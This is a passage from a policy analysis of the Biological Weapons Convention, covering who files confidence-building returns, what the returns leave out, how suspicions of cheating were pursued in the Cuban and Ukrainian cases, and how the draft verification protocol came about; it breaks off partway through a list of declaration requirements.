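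These accounts suggest that the governments that don't file are mostly those of small or poor countries. Switzerland said in August 2025 that filing could be a real challenge, particularly for smaller members, and Panama said that developing countries like itself struggled to prepare returns. Bhutan argued that the main problem for many was a lack of lasting technical capacity, not of political will. Smith and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from earlier studies of the BWC and Resolution 1540. This explanation is plausible, but a government that simply didn't want to describe its laboratories would also prefer to give it.

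Some of the practical problems are plausible whatever the motives. In many countries the national contact point has no legal authority to demand information from other ministries, let alone from universities and companies. Shearer and colleagues' interviewees also said it can be hard to know which laboratories and programmes are relevant and who runs them. A large country may have dozens to check across several ministries, while a small country may have very few but only one official with time to look for them.

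Officials also change jobs. In late 2024 the ISU held a workshop for national contact points from about 90 countries, and around 60 people answered a survey there. The largest group, 42 per cent, had worked on CBMs for only one or two years. A third said they spent more than two weeks on each return. When the ISU asked how well prepared they felt, 39 per cent said they had basic knowledge but needed more guidance, and another 10 per cent said they would need significant help. Feakes cautioned that the group was not necessarily representative. Contact points as a whole are probably less prepared than those surveyed, because a country that sends someone to Geneva for a BWC workshop is likely to be better organised than one that does not.

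Reporting fatigue is another problem. The official who prepares the CBM return may also have to write the country's reports under Resolution 1540 and help with the yearly self-assessments under the International Health Regulations and the Joint External Evaluations, in which outside experts review a country's readiness for health emergencies. All of these cover some of the same laboratories and laws. A government could collect the information once and use it several times, but only if someone knew what each system requires and which ministry has the answers. A country with one overworked official is the least likely to have such a person.

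Governments also weigh the effort of filing against what they get from it. Shearer and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which low participation makes the returns less useful, so fewer governments think it is worth taking part. Doubts about the accuracy of the returns and the lack of analysis of their contents also discourage governments from taking part.

Some benefits, though, don't depend on what other countries do. Many delegations told Shearer and colleagues that preparing a return had helped them understand their own country's biological research and find gaps in its rules. It also gave officials in different ministries a reason to talk to each other. For a government that has never listed its high-risk laboratories, preparing a return may be more useful than anything it learns from other countries' returns.

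### Why more governments file now

Between 2020 and August 2025, the number of members that had never filed fell from 62 to 35. Slightly more than 27 countries must have filed for the first time in that period, because some countries joined the treaty during those years and had not yet filed when they joined. Only one country filed its first report in 2020, while nine did so in the first seven and a half months of 2025.

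Feakes attributes most of the increase to outreach, along with greater interest among members. Since 2022 the ISU has held 55 training events on CBMs, with 1,888 participants from 145 member countries and one non-member. It concentrates on countries that have asked for help and those that have filed irregularly or not at all. Experts from 22 countries have taken part to explain how they prepare their returns. The ISU also offers a guide in all six UN languages, an online course and comments on drafts. Cuba, Britain and the United States have each offered to help other members directly.

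This plausibly works because the first return is by far the hardest. Once a government has found the right people and learned what the forms mean, it can reuse most of the work. Shearer and colleagues found that, of the 128 countries that had filed a first return by 2020, 88 filed in at least half of the following years. Many of those had filed steadily since the system began, so the researchers also repeated the calculation without these early filers. Of the remaining 90 countries, 54 met the same threshold.

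Training probably doesn't explain all of the rise, though. Filing had been increasing since 2018 and passed half of the membership in 2021, before the first of the 55 events. Countries that ask for training are also already interested, and some would probably have filed without it. With 145 countries taking part, few are left for comparison. The new platform can't explain much of the rise either, since most governments don't use it to file.

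Another likely cause is the "step-by-step approach" that Japan has promoted, in which a government begins with whatever it has, perhaps a single form, and adds the rest over several years. Japan and other countries presented the idea in a working paper to the 2022 review conference. The approach needed no one's permission, because returns have never had a minimum length. Germany has also long supported it, and Britain pointed out at a meeting in August 2025 that the platform already allows it. The main argument for it is that some information is better than none. Delegates at that meeting agreed that partial returns were a good way to start but wanted full returns to remain the goal.

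This makes the totals harder to interpret, because a country that sends in one form counts as much as a country that describes every laboratory and vaccine plant it has. If many of the recent first-time filers took the step-by-step route, the information reported has grown more slowly than the number of returns.

The increase may also be fragile. Voluntary contributions pay for most of the outreach, and Feakes warned that the progress of recent years "could be reversed" if they stopped. The ISU has little other money. When Shearer and colleagues wrote, the BWC's entire annual budget was a little over $2 million. Feakes suggested that members consider paying for some of the work through assessed contributions, the fixed share of the budget that each member owes. Iran preferred to use voluntary funds for some of this work and to hold the training online, which would be cheaper.

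If the money ran out, the governments that have filed every year for decades would probably continue. Recent first-time filers are the most likely to stop. Many of them needed help to start and have had only a year or two to make filing routine, so a single change of staff could interrupt it.

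## What the reports leave out and who reads them

Governments now file more returns than ever, but a return can reassure other countries only if it is reasonably complete and somebody there reads it. In an August 2025 briefing, Feakes called the returns "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification" and said that members did not design them for judging whether a country complies with the treaty (United Nations, 2025). They are meant only to reduce doubts and suspicions, and the evidence that they do even that is fairly weak.

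### The Johns Hopkins interviews

The most detailed evidence comes from Shearer and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University. They invited more than 160 people and offices in 87 countries to talk about the returns, and held 37 interviews with 53 people from 24 countries. Of the interviewees, 38 worked on or with national delegations to the BWC and 15 were independent experts. The researchers promised not to attribute remarks to anyone.

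Four members of the team then labelled passages in the transcripts and notes with codes from a list of 73. Some codes marked a subject, such as a particular form, and others marked the speaker's attitude or how feasible a proposal seemed. The team counted how often each code appeared and how often two codes fell on the same passage. They looked more closely at any subject that came up in at least ten interviews, or that delegations and independent experts raised at markedly different rates. They also picked some subjects in advance, so that a point made by only a few people would not be overlooked.

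These counts reflect what people talked about and don't measure how many governments hold a given view, because the interviewers let each conversation follow the interviewee's priorities and did not put every question to everyone. About half of the invitations to delegations went unanswered, and 11 governments declined. Some officials may also have been guarded with an American organisation. Most of the countries that took part had filed for many years, and a group like this probably thinks better of the returns than most governments do, which makes its complaints harder to dismiss.

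Interviewees generally thought the returns help transparency somewhat, but saw major obstacles. Shearer and colleagues are harsher in their introduction, writing that the measures "have not made a meaningful impact" on confidence in compliance.

Many interviewees worried that returns were incomplete or wrong. Several said governments share only what they want to, because no law obliges them to do more. They also thought governments were unlikely to report anything incriminating or anything not already available elsewhere. If they are right, a diligent reader would learn little new even from an honest return.

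Interviewees' most serious worry was deliberate concealment by certain countries, which the study does not name, but they also described innocent errors. Governments differ over what counts as biodefence, key terms change meaning in translation, and an official with little time can miss a laboratory. Feakes told members that governments do not even fill in the cover sheet the same way. An empty form could therefore mean that a country has no relevant work, that the official could not find it, or that someone chose to leave it out.

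Readers have no agreed way to ask which it is. Article V of the treaty obliges members to consult one another about problems, but only a few delegations described contacting another government about a return. Several interviewees wanted a friendlier, less official way than an Article V consultation for one country to ask another for context. They feared that anything resembling an audit would discourage governments from filing.

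### Russia's account of the Soviet programme

The Soviet Union filed returns from 1987 while Biopreparat was still developing weapons. The Soviet government denied having an offensive programme, so those returns can't have revealed one. Omitting it was easy because the forms of that period covered laboratories and outbreaks but not weapons programmes. An official could have described an institute's buildings accurately without mentioning its weapons work.

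Form F, which members added in 1991, does cover weapons programmes. A government has to say whether it has had an offensive programme since 1946 and, if so, give its dates and summarise what it involved. In 1992 Russia acknowledged on this form that an offensive programme had existed from 1946 until March 1992. This was a remarkable admission, since the programme had continued for 17 years after the BWC took effect. However, the governments most concerned already believed that the programme had existed. Pasechnik had defected more than two years earlier, and British and American experts had already visited four of the institutes.

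A summary also leaves a lot of room to be vague. The US State Department has complained for years that Russia's returns do not show whether it destroyed what was left of the programme or converted it to peaceful use. Russia, however, told the August 2025 meeting that it volunteers more information than the forms require.

The returns from before 1992 clearly omitted information on purpose. The later ones are harder to judge. A new government that had just inherited a secret programme might not have known everything about it, particularly the military part. That could excuse a thin account in 1992, but Russia could have added to it every year since. Even so, the thin account is weak evidence that Russia is protecting a current programme, because it might only want to avoid embarrassment or keep old weapons research from spreading.

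South Africa's returns to other BWC members also look doubtful when compared with the public record of its apartheid-era programme. A truth commission, the criminal trial of the programme's former head and a later disciplinary hearing made much about the programme public. Few countries have held such hearings, so outsiders can rarely make this comparison.

### The American projects revealed in 2001

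The United States also left out relevant work, though of a different kind. *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, September 2001) described three secret projects that the government had never disclosed.

In the first, called Clear Vision, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) built a model of a small Soviet bomb that releases germs as a fine mist. The agency had heard that at least one country was trying to buy such bombs, and its own spies had failed to get one. In the second, Pentagon experts assembled a germ factory in the Nevada desert from parts that anyone could buy, to show how easily terrorists could do the same. According to *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001), they apparently also wanted to find out whether a small plant gives off recognisable signs. Both teams tested with harmless substitutes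 for germs. The third project was a plan to recreate a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described in 1997, and to test the American vaccine against it.

States declare their national biodefence programmes in Part 2 of Form A. If the bomb model and the factory were defensive, as the government maintained, they belonged there. The omission of the anthrax project matters less, because the Pentagon had not yet made the strain and a return covers only the previous year.

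Government lawyers had concluded that Clear Vision was legal because its purpose was defensive. After the tests ended in 2000, a State Department official argued that the treaty bans weapons, including part of a bomb, whatever the reason for building them. The disagreement comes from the wording of Article I, which applies a test of purpose and quantity to germs and toxins but has a separate clause banning weapons and equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes". The Soviet engineers had designed the bomb for that, but the CIA built its copy, which lacked a fuse and other parts, to study it. Both readings are reasonable, and the BWC has no body to choose between them.

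Others disagreed about the projects as a whole. Brugger reports that Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US arms control agency, called the government's reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation". James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, thought the research as described to him was "foolish, but not illegal". According to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversial US Biological Warfare Research* (2001), a Russian official said that developing a new anthrax strain would violate the ban, although Russian scientists had created the strain in question.

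This omission was deliberate too, since the agencies were keeping the projects secret. But a government may also hide lawful work, for instance to avoid showing enemies where it is vulnerable. The missing bomb parts and harmless test substances fit the American explanation, and none of the three projects shows that the United States was building an arsenal. Foreign governments, though, had no good way to confirm that it wasn't. Some American officials admitted to Miller and colleagues that Washington would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had done the same. A European official told Brugger that other countries would now find it easier to pass off questionable work as biodefence.

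The omission may have been partly unintentional. The Pentagon did not report the factory to the White House, and former officials said nobody had briefed President Clinton on the programmes. The official who compiled the American return probably did not know about them either.

Leonard thought the United States should do such experiments openly, since openness is evidence of good intentions. A short entry on Form A about a small plant that grew harmless bacteria would have prompted awkward questions, but it would also have made the later newspaper story much less alarming. The government could have left out the technical results, the part most useful to an enemy.

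The question became more important after 2001 because American biodefence grew quickly. Tucker reports in *Biological Threat Assessment* that the government was spending $414 million on civilian biodefence at the time of that year's anthrax attacks and requested about $7.6 billion for 2005. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* argues that recreating threats to study them makes biological attacks more likely, because it weakens the international norm against deliberately causing disease. That claim is hard to test, but a larger programme gives foreign governments more activities that they could mistake for weapons work.

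### Forms that miss modern laboratories

Even a government that answered every question fully and honestly would leave out much of what its neighbours might want to know. Several of Shearer and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that scientists can do a lot of work on dangerous microbes in laboratories below the highest containment level, BSL-4. This work may never appear in a return. Yet a country with a large research sector might have so many lower-level laboratories that listing them all would be impractical.

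Some of the questions have also become much less useful. Figures on staff and floor space mattered when a weapons programme needed large-scale production, but modern methods let a much smaller team do comparable work, often in a university or a company. News of outbreaks and lists of scientific papers were hard to get in 1987, but anyone can now find both online, usually long before the yearly return arrives.

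Interviewees suggested asking governments to describe their research programmes instead of listing papers, and to explain how they enforce their laws as well as giving the titles. These changes would probably make the returns more informative. The returns would also take more work to prepare, and interviewees repeatedly warned that fewer governments might file as a result.

Russia has proposed two additions to the confidence-building measures, on military biological work in other countries and on factories that make animal vaccines. Several interviewees thought the proposal was politically motivated. One would have liked the information in principle but could not take the request seriously, partly because someone might use the answers for disinformation. Some also feared that the question about work abroad would cast suspicion on ordinary scientific cooperation, particularly with poorer countries.

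Members discussed possible improvements to the measures in February 2026 but reached no conclusion, partly because they disagreed about whether even to list past proposals, according to CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026). Russia was still pushing for its own proposals that August.

### Who reads the returns

Defectors exposed the Soviet programme and journalists exposed the American projects. No reader of the returns appears to have noticed either gap.

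One reason may be that there are few readers. At its workshop for national contact points in late 2024, the ISU asked how often they looked at other countries' returns:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Regularly | 7% |
| Sometimes | 34% |
| Hardly ever | 30% |
| Not at all | 29% |

About 60 people answered the poll, so probably four or so were regular readers, and contact points who stayed at home may well read even less. But a contact point's main job is to prepare a return, and an intelligence analyst or a diplomat in the same government might read other countries' returns without the contact point knowing. The poll is therefore better evidence about the people who write the returns than about governments as a whole.

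Figures from the online platform also suggest a small readership. By August 2025 the platform had just over 440 registered users from 126 member countries. About a third of members had no registered user, so presumably nobody from those countries could open a restricted return on the platform.

Shearer and colleagues' interviewees said that even rich countries can't study every return, and may concentrate on neighbours or on countries they already suspect. This is a sensible way to use a small staff. A return is most useful when a reader can compare it with other evidence, such as satellite pictures or scientific papers, and a few careful readers with access to good intelligence could learn more from the archive than many casual ones. But most members don't have that intelligence, and would have to rely on what better-informed governments chose to tell them. France objected to much the same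 inequality in 1971.

The ISU publishes figures on participation, but has neither the staff nor the mandate to analyse what the returns contain. In August 2025 Switzerland complained that the ISU's reports were purely statistical, and supported a draft proposal for the ISU to compile factual information from the returns. Iran asked where the information would come from and insisted that the ISU should not use open sources. Without open sources, the ISU would have nothing to check the returns against.

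Language differences make the reports even harder to read. Most governments file in English, but the rest use the other five UN languages, and the ISU does not produce official translations. One interviewee recalled an estimate of about $1 million a year for human translators, which is nearly half of the BWC's budget. The new platform offers machine translation, but when the ISU announced this feature in 2023, it worked only on public returns because it relied on outside software. Machine translation could also change the wording slightly and make lawful work look suspicious.

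Current language models can read and compare a couple of thousand documents without special training. Some interviewees hoped that AI could analyse the returns, and their worry that there might be too few to train a model is now out of date. Getting permission is harder, because many governments would have to agree to let an outside company's system process their restricted returns.

Restriction also keeps most returns from university researchers and campaign groups, who might have the most time to read them and could do some of the analysis that governments and the ISU don't do. Only 31 of the 104 returns were public in 2023, and the share had risen only slightly, to 35 per cent, by August 2025. The public returns may also be the less interesting ones, if governments with something to hide prefer restriction.

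A government can have good reasons to restrict a return, such as not wanting to publish the location of dangerous microbes. But several interviewees noted that governments routinely disclose similar or more sensitive information in reports under Resolution 1540 and in international health assessments. Multiple delegations suggested letting governments restrict particular parts of a return and publish the rest. This would address most security worries and seems a better default than restricting the whole return.

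The contact points at the workshop were more interested in discussing returns than in reading them, and 77 per cent said they saw value in some kind of collective discussion. Saying so in a poll did not commit them to anything, and they might be less keen once their own country's return was on the agenda. Still, a regular discussion would give officials a reason to read the returns and a polite way to ask questions about them. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2011), published before that year's review conference, argued for periodic collective reviews with a role for outside groups. Members have not set up such a review.

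### Why governments file reports that few people read

Shearer and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which readers and filers discourage each other. An analyst who wants to compare laboratories across a region can't do much if half the countries are missing, so they spend the time on something else. Officials who prepare returns notice that nobody asks about the filings, and some put in less effort or stop filing.

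The researchers think the same process could run in reverse, with more analysis making the returns more valuable and so attracting more filers. That is plausible but doesn't fit the recent record very well. Filing has risen steadily since 2018, with little sign that more people are reading the returns. Governments evidently file for other reasons too, such as the ISU's training and a wish to look like responsible members. The lack of readers may therefore harm the quality of the returns more than their number, because an official who expects no questions can copy last year's answers and still count as having filed.

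Governments also learn about their own laboratories and laws by compiling a return, even if no foreign official reads it. Compiling one every year reveals changes, such as a new research programme or a law that no longer covers what laboratories do. Interviewees told Shearer and colleagues that people often overlook this benefit, and speakers at BWC meetings mostly talk about participation and transparency.

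This benefit is little evidence that the exchange builds confidence between countries, since a government could learn just as much by compiling its return and never sending it. Still, better knowledge at home can prevent some of the incidents that make other countries suspicious. A former senior official in the Clinton White House conceded that somebody should have been responsible for checking the secret projects against the country's treaty commitments. A thorough yearly return would have given somebody a reason to ask about the projects, though the Pentagon and the CIA would still have needed to answer.

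## How governments have pursued suspicions of cheating

A government that doubts another country's CBM return can ask for consultations under Article V of the BWC or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. If it thinks someone has used a biological weapon, it can also ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate. In fifty years, members have held two formal meetings under Article V and lodged one complaint under Article VI. None of these produced a finding on whether anyone had broken the treaty.

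### The three procedures

| | Article V consultation | Article VI complaint | Secretary-General's mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | Any BWC member | Any BWC member | Any UN member |
| Who decides | The states taking part, by consensus | The Security Council, with at least nine of its 15 votes | The Secretary-General |
| What evidence it can demand | None, though members have agreed that an accused state should reply promptly and specifically | BWC members must cooperate with an investigation if the Council starts one | None without the cooperation of the states concerned |
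| Who can block it | Any participant, including the accused | Any of the five permanent members, by veto | Whoever controls the site, by refusing entry |

Governments can do most of their consulting under Article V privately, by diplomatic note or conversation, without telling other members. At the 1986 and 1991 review conferences, members also created a more public procedure, the formal consultative meeting. A member requests one through Russia, Britain or the United States, the treaty's official custodians. Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, quotes a 1972 warning by the legal expert Jozef Goldblat that direct consultation was "redundant" between friendly nations and "inoperative" between countries at war. Many suspicions arise between countries that are neither friendly nor at war, but both formal meetings so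 far have fitted Goldblat's warning well.

Article VI lets a government that "finds" a breach complain to the Security Council, and the complaint should include "all possible evidence", so a government with only a suspicion has to come close to proving its case before anyone investigates. Negotiators considered a companion resolution in which the Council would have promised to act on complaints without using the veto, but dropped the idea. The treaty's members have never agreed how an investigation would work. BWC complaints go straight to the Council, and the treaty's other members then lose any say in them, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention a specialised organisation handles complaints and can refer grave ones to the Council.

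The Secretary-General's mechanism is separate from the BWC. The UN set it up in the 1980s, after the use of chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq War. The Secretary-General can send experts without a Council vote, so a veto can't stop them, but they still need access to the site. In March 1988 UN investigators could not get to Halabja, an Iraqi city that Iraq had attacked with chemical weapons, because Iran controlled it. In 2013 a team working under the mechanism confirmed the use of the nerve agent sarin near Damascus, but its mandate did not include identifying who had used it.

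The mechanism also covers only the alleged use of a weapon. It would not have applied to Biopreparat's secret work, and probably not to the Sverdlovsk outbreak, which was an accident.

### Cuba's charge against the United States

On 21 October 1996 an American spray plane, normally used against drug crops, crossed Cuba on an authorised flight from Florida to Grand Cayman and released a cloud of smoke. Cuba then found an infestation of *Thrips palmi*, a tiny insect that damages vegetable crops, and in December asked the United States to explain the cloud. The United States replied in February 1997 that the pilot had made smoke so that a nearby Cuban airliner could see the plane.

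Cuba was not satisfied and took the matter to the UN's food agency, the Secretary-General and the UN Disarmament Commission, which did nothing. The US State Department called the charge "deliberate disinformation". On 30 June Cuba invoked Article V and asked Russia to convene the first formal consultative meeting.

The British ambassador Ian Soutar chaired the meeting, which lasted three days that August. Afterwards he said it was clear that the flight and the infestation had both occurred, but that the meeting had not established a causal link between them, according to a news report archived by the Federation of American Scientists. The meeting's *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997) records that members disagreed about what to do next. Some thought important questions remained open. Others thought members had met their duty to consult by holding the meeting,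 which is a very low standard.

As a compromise, members could send Soutar written comments, including from their technical experts, and twelve did. In December Soutar reported that it had "not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion", partly because the subject was technically complex and too much time had passed.

The public evidence for Cuba's charge was weak. The infestation came after the flight, but *Thrips palmi* spreads without anyone's help and had already reached other Caribbean islands. The timing is also uncertain. Zanders writes that Cuba discovered the infestation in December 1996, while *Further details on Thrips palmi in Cuba* (1997), from the European plant-health organisation EPPO, dates the first finding to March 1997.

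Investigators could have learned much more by comparing where the infestation began with the flight path, or by testing the insects' DNA to see where they came from. Cuba asked for an investigation, but the United States opposed one, saying it had already explained itself. Zanders points out that the United States could have sought independent DNA tests, and that Cuba could have asked the Secretary-General to investigate. Neither did, and both let the matter drop. Even proof linking the flight to the infestation would not have settled whether the BWC covers insects.

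### Russia's charge against the United States and Ukraine

The laboratories Russia cited in its accusation did exist and had received American money. After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States paid to secure former Soviet weapons sites and give weapons scientists peaceful work. In 2005 the Pentagon and Ukraine's health ministry signed an agreement to keep dangerous microbes and expertise from people who would misuse them.

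On 6 March 2022, ten days after invading Ukraine, Russia said it had found traces of a military biological programme there, financed by the Pentagon. It raised the charge in the Security Council on 11 March, 18 March and 13 May. Zanders reports that many of the documents Russia presented as secret had been on public websites for years. Russia also treated the destruction of samples in Ukrainian laboratories as a cover-up, but scientists had destroyed them on the World Health Organization's advice, to prevent an accidental release during the fighting.

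Russia seems to have first put questions directly to the United States on 13 June, asking for a reply within ten days. The Americans answered that the attached documents were "unreadable or virtually unreadable", asked for better copies and promised a response within 30 days of receiving them. Russia refused and, on 29 June, requested a formal consultative meeting.

The meeting opened in Geneva on 26 August and did most of its work between 5 and 9 September. It took place in private, with 89 BWC members and Syria, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it. Participants could publish their papers, though, and more than 70 are available. In one of these, published by the United Nations (2022), Russia claimed to have over 2,000 pages of documents about research in 46 laboratories. Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, identifies four main points in the Russian case:

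- an American patent with possible uses in biological warfare;
- collections of microbes that, according to Russia, had little to do with the diseases common in Ukraine;
- a Turkish drone that could carry equipment for spraying more than 20 litres of aerosol;
- the Pentagon's funding.

All four could fit a peaceful purpose. A public health laboratory, for example, may keep samples of a rare disease to help it recognise the next case. The United States and Ukraine replied with long technical presentations, and the Americans argued that much of their assistance was the kind of peaceful cooperation that Article X encourages.

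Lentzos went through the papers and public statements to see where each government stood:

| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Accused the United States and Ukraine of a violation | 1 (Russia) |
| Supported Russia's use of the process and thought it had raised questions to answer | 8 |
| Rejected the charge | 42, not counting the two accused |
| Supported the treaty and the consultation process without taking a side | 12 |
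| Expressed no public view | 25 |

This was a heavy diplomatic defeat for Russia. Eight states, including China, Cuba and Iran, partly supported it, but none of them formally alleged a breach. The count is weaker evidence about the laboratories, because many of the governments counted were judging their allies or enemies, and none had sent inspectors. After two days of presentations, Canada announced an "unambiguous conclusion" that the American-supported work complied with the BWC (Government of Canada, *Statement by Canada to Formal Article V Consultative Meeting*, 2022).

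Members could not put even this lopsided result on record, because all of them, including Russia, had to agree to the wording. The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) contains the sentence "No consensus was reached regarding the outcome". It also repeats, nearly word for word, a line from 1997 welcoming the fact that both sides had "sought to clarify their positions".

Russia's conduct suggests that it did not want answers. According to Zanders, its delegation kept raising new issues while the United States and Ukraine were answering earlier ones. On the first day of the main session, other delegations discovered that Russia was already collecting signatures for a statement deploring the outcome.

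### The Security Council vote

On 24 October Russia lodged the treaty's first Article VI complaint. Lentzos notes that its 310-page dossier contained the same information that the treaty's members had seen in Geneva. Russia also drafted a resolution to set up a commission of inquiry made up of the UN Security Council's 15 members, which included Russia and the United States but not Ukraine. The commission would have had to report by 30 November.

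The Council met three days later. The UN's disarmament office repeated that it knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, but added that it had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate. Russia had already dismissed such assurances in March, arguing that the office relied on Ukraine's CBM returns and could not check them. Russia was right about this, but it did not show that the returns were false.

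On 2 November Russia and China voted for the resolution. Britain, France and the United States voted against it, and the ten elected members abstained. The resolution needed nine votes and got two, so it would have failed even without the votes against.

The ten elected members had agreed beforehand to abstain together, for different reasons. Some had already rejected the charge. Others did not object to an investigation in principle but wanted a precise mandate, and Russia did not take up their suggestions. Mexico said no commission could do the job in 28 days, and Norway objected to a complainant drafting the resolution on its own complaint. Several also said that a government that had failed to persuade one international body should bring new evidence to the next. Gabon, however, had told the Council a week earlier that the allegations were serious enough to investigate. The abstentions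 are good evidence that the elected members disliked Russia's proposal, but they are not a finding that the accusations against the laboratories were false.

The vote also left open whether a permanent member can veto an investigation. Permanent members can veto substantive decisions but not procedural ones, and the Council's president announced that the resolution had failed for lack of votes, without mentioning a veto. Zanders infers from this that the vote was procedural, though lawyers for at least one permanent member disagreed. If Zanders is right, nine votes might be enough to start an investigation that a permanent member opposes. That member would probably argue hard that the vote was substantive.

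The dispute continued at the BWC's review conference a few weeks later. Russia refused to let the final document mention the results of the meeting and the vote, and members did not agree on a review of how the treaty was working. In August 2023, Russia told other members that its questions were still pending and that it could request another consultative meeting whenever it had new evidence.

### The American compliance reports

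Some governments reach their own conclusions instead. The United States does so most publicly, because Congress requires the State Department to report every year on whether other countries are keeping their arms control promises. The US State Department (2025) made four findings about the BWC in its April 2025 edition:

- Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme and is violating the treaty.
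- North Korea has one too and is also in violation.
- Iran has not given up its intention to research biological agents for offensive purposes, and its activities raise concerns about compliance.
- China has done research with possible weapons uses, including work on toxins, which raises concerns. The United States also can't tell whether China has eliminated an earlier weapons programme.

The CBM returns are part of the evidence. China has filed every year since 1989 but has never disclosed a past offensive programme, though the United States believes it had one from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. Russia has consistently reported "nothing new to declare" about its biodefence research while extensively renovating a military virology institute at Sergiyev Posad that once worked on weapons. North Korea has filed one return, in 1990, with nothing in it.

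None of this would prove a violation on its own. A country could renovate a virology institute and keep quiet about it for defensive reasons, as the United States did with some of its own projects before 2001. The classified evidence may be much stronger, but other governments have to take that on trust. American intelligence was right about the Soviet programme and wrong about Iraq's stockpiles in 2003, so its record is a reason to take the findings seriously but not to treat them as settled.

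Even a simple factual claim in the report is hard to reconcile with other records. The State Department writes that Iran has filed only two returns since 2011, in 2016 and 2021. The ISU's September 2025 background document for the United Nations lists Iran among the countries that filed in at least three of the past five years. Either Iran sent in several late returns between April and September, or one of the two accounts is wrong.

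The accused governments mostly answer with general denials. The Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, dismissed the 2021 edition as "information noise" that lacked conclusive evidence and ignored American failings, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. The Washington Times (2022), citing the following year's edition, reported that China had refused for two years running to meet American officials about their concerns. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, restates the country's support for a complete ban on all weapons of mass destruction. In its returns, Iran has denied having a biodefence programme but acknowledged "some defensive studies". North Korea's closest thing to an answer within the CBM system is an empty return.

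The United States has never called a formal consultative meeting about Russia, despite accusing it outright of breaking the treaty. The two governments did not discuss the matter in 2024. This is understandable, since Russia could block consensus at a meeting in Geneva and veto action by the UN Security Council, and the United States might have to reveal secret sources to persuade other countries. It imposed sanctions instead, including on three Russian government bodies in May 2024. Sanctions don't require other countries' agreement, but they don't help third countries judge whether the accusation is true.

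### What an independent investigator could add

An independent team would probably have helped most in the Cuban case. The dispute was about one flight and one pest, and much of the evidence was in fields that Cuba wanted investigators to see. Soutar drew this lesson at the time and urged members to finish the verification protocol they were negotiating, which was to include investigations.

An investigation in Ukraine would have been much harder. Russia said it had taken key documents from laboratories in territory it occupied, so investigators could not have ruled out tampering. They would also have needed Ukraine's permission to enter. Russia would almost certainly have rejected a finding it disliked. Georgia let foreign experts visit an American-funded laboratory near Tbilisi and described the visit to other BWC members in 2018, but Russia kept making accusations about the laboratory.

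A finding can be useful even if it doesn't convince the accuser. At the 2022 meeting, 37 states either took no side or published no view. Some were avoiding a quarrel with a powerful country, and no report would have changed that. Others had only the claims of the governments involved, and an independent account of what was in the laboratories would have helped them decide.

Russia secured five Security Council meetings and a week of talks in Geneva over an accusation that no other state formally endorsed. Members could discourage such accusations by requiring stronger evidence before a meeting or an investigation, as several Council members wanted, but a small country with a genuine suspicion and no spy satellites would struggle to meet that standard. It seems better to keep accusations easy to make and have a neutral team ready to check them quickly, so that a government making a false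 one risks a public finding against it.

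## How the proposed verification protocol would have worked

BWC members once came fairly close to having such a team. During the 1990s they designed an international organisation that could send experts to laboratories and factories, and by 2001 they had a complete draft of the treaty to create it, known as the protocol. The protocol would also have required declarations that went well beyond the CBM returns. The United States rejected the draft that July, so nobody tried the system as a whole, but the rules are detailed enough to show step by step how it would have worked.

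### What the government experts concluded

In September 1991 the third review conference asked government experts to examine ways of verifying the treaty "from a scientific and technical standpoint". The group, called VEREX, met four times in 1992 and 1993 under Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian diplomat. It examined 21 measures, some of which work from a distance, such as declarations, satellite surveillance and monitoring of scientific publications. Others need people or instruments on site, for example to interview staff, audit records or take samples.

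According to VEREX's *Report* (1993), the experts asked how much information each measure would give and whether it could separate forbidden work from permitted work or settle a doubt about compliance. They also asked what it would cost and whether it would hold back research or expose companies' secrets. They agreed that no single measure could "differentiate conclusively between prohibited and permitted activity".

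The experts also looked at five example combinations of measures. One combined declarations, information shared between governments, satellite pictures and visual inspection. They found that some measures would achieve more together than the sum of their separate contributions, for example by giving inspectors a narrower focus and better information. Declarations were the measure they most often found useful to combine with others. But some weaknesses remained in every combination, and combining measures could also make weaknesses worse.

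The experts concluded that some of the measures would help strengthen the treaty. They did not say which ones members should adopt, because designing a system was outside their mandate and they needed consensus for every sentence. BWPP reported that diplomats discussing verification in 2023 again broadly accepted the experts' main finding, that no single technique would be enough.

### From the study to a draft treaty

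Members held a special conference in September 1994 to decide what to do with the study. In the United Nations' *Non-Paper of the Chairman of the Committee of the Whole* (1994), the chairman noted that this was the first opportunity to bring political considerations into the matter. The conference created the Ad Hoc Group, a negotiating body open to all BWC members. The journal editorial *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* quotes the group's mandate, which was to consider "appropriate measures, including possible verification measures" and draft proposals for a legally binding instrument. The word "possible" let governments join the talks without agreeing that the treaty could be verified.

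Representatives of more than 50 countries began meeting in Geneva in January 1995, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the BWC*. From 1997 they worked on a "rolling text", in which square brackets marked the wording still in dispute. By 2001 they had settled the easier points, and governments would compromise on the rest only if they gained something elsewhere. Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, told Congress that work on the rolling text had become "sterile" (International Information Programs, *U.S. Negotiator Testifies on Biological Weapons Convention*, 2001).

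Tóth, who chaired this group too, spent months consulting delegations privately. On 30 March 2001 he issued his own version of the protocol, with a compromise on every unresolved point. The United Nations' *Protocol to the Convention* (2001) is 210 pages long. Mahley thought Tóth had designed it "to make no country really happy".

### Which sites governments had to declare

Each government would start with a declaration about the past. It would cover any offensive programme between 1946 and the date the BWC took effect for that country, and any defensive programme in the ten years before the protocol did. After that, a declaration of current activities would be due by 30 April every year. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The Composite Protocol Text*, list what a government had to include:

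- its biodefence programme, with a summary of the work and details of the larger facilities;
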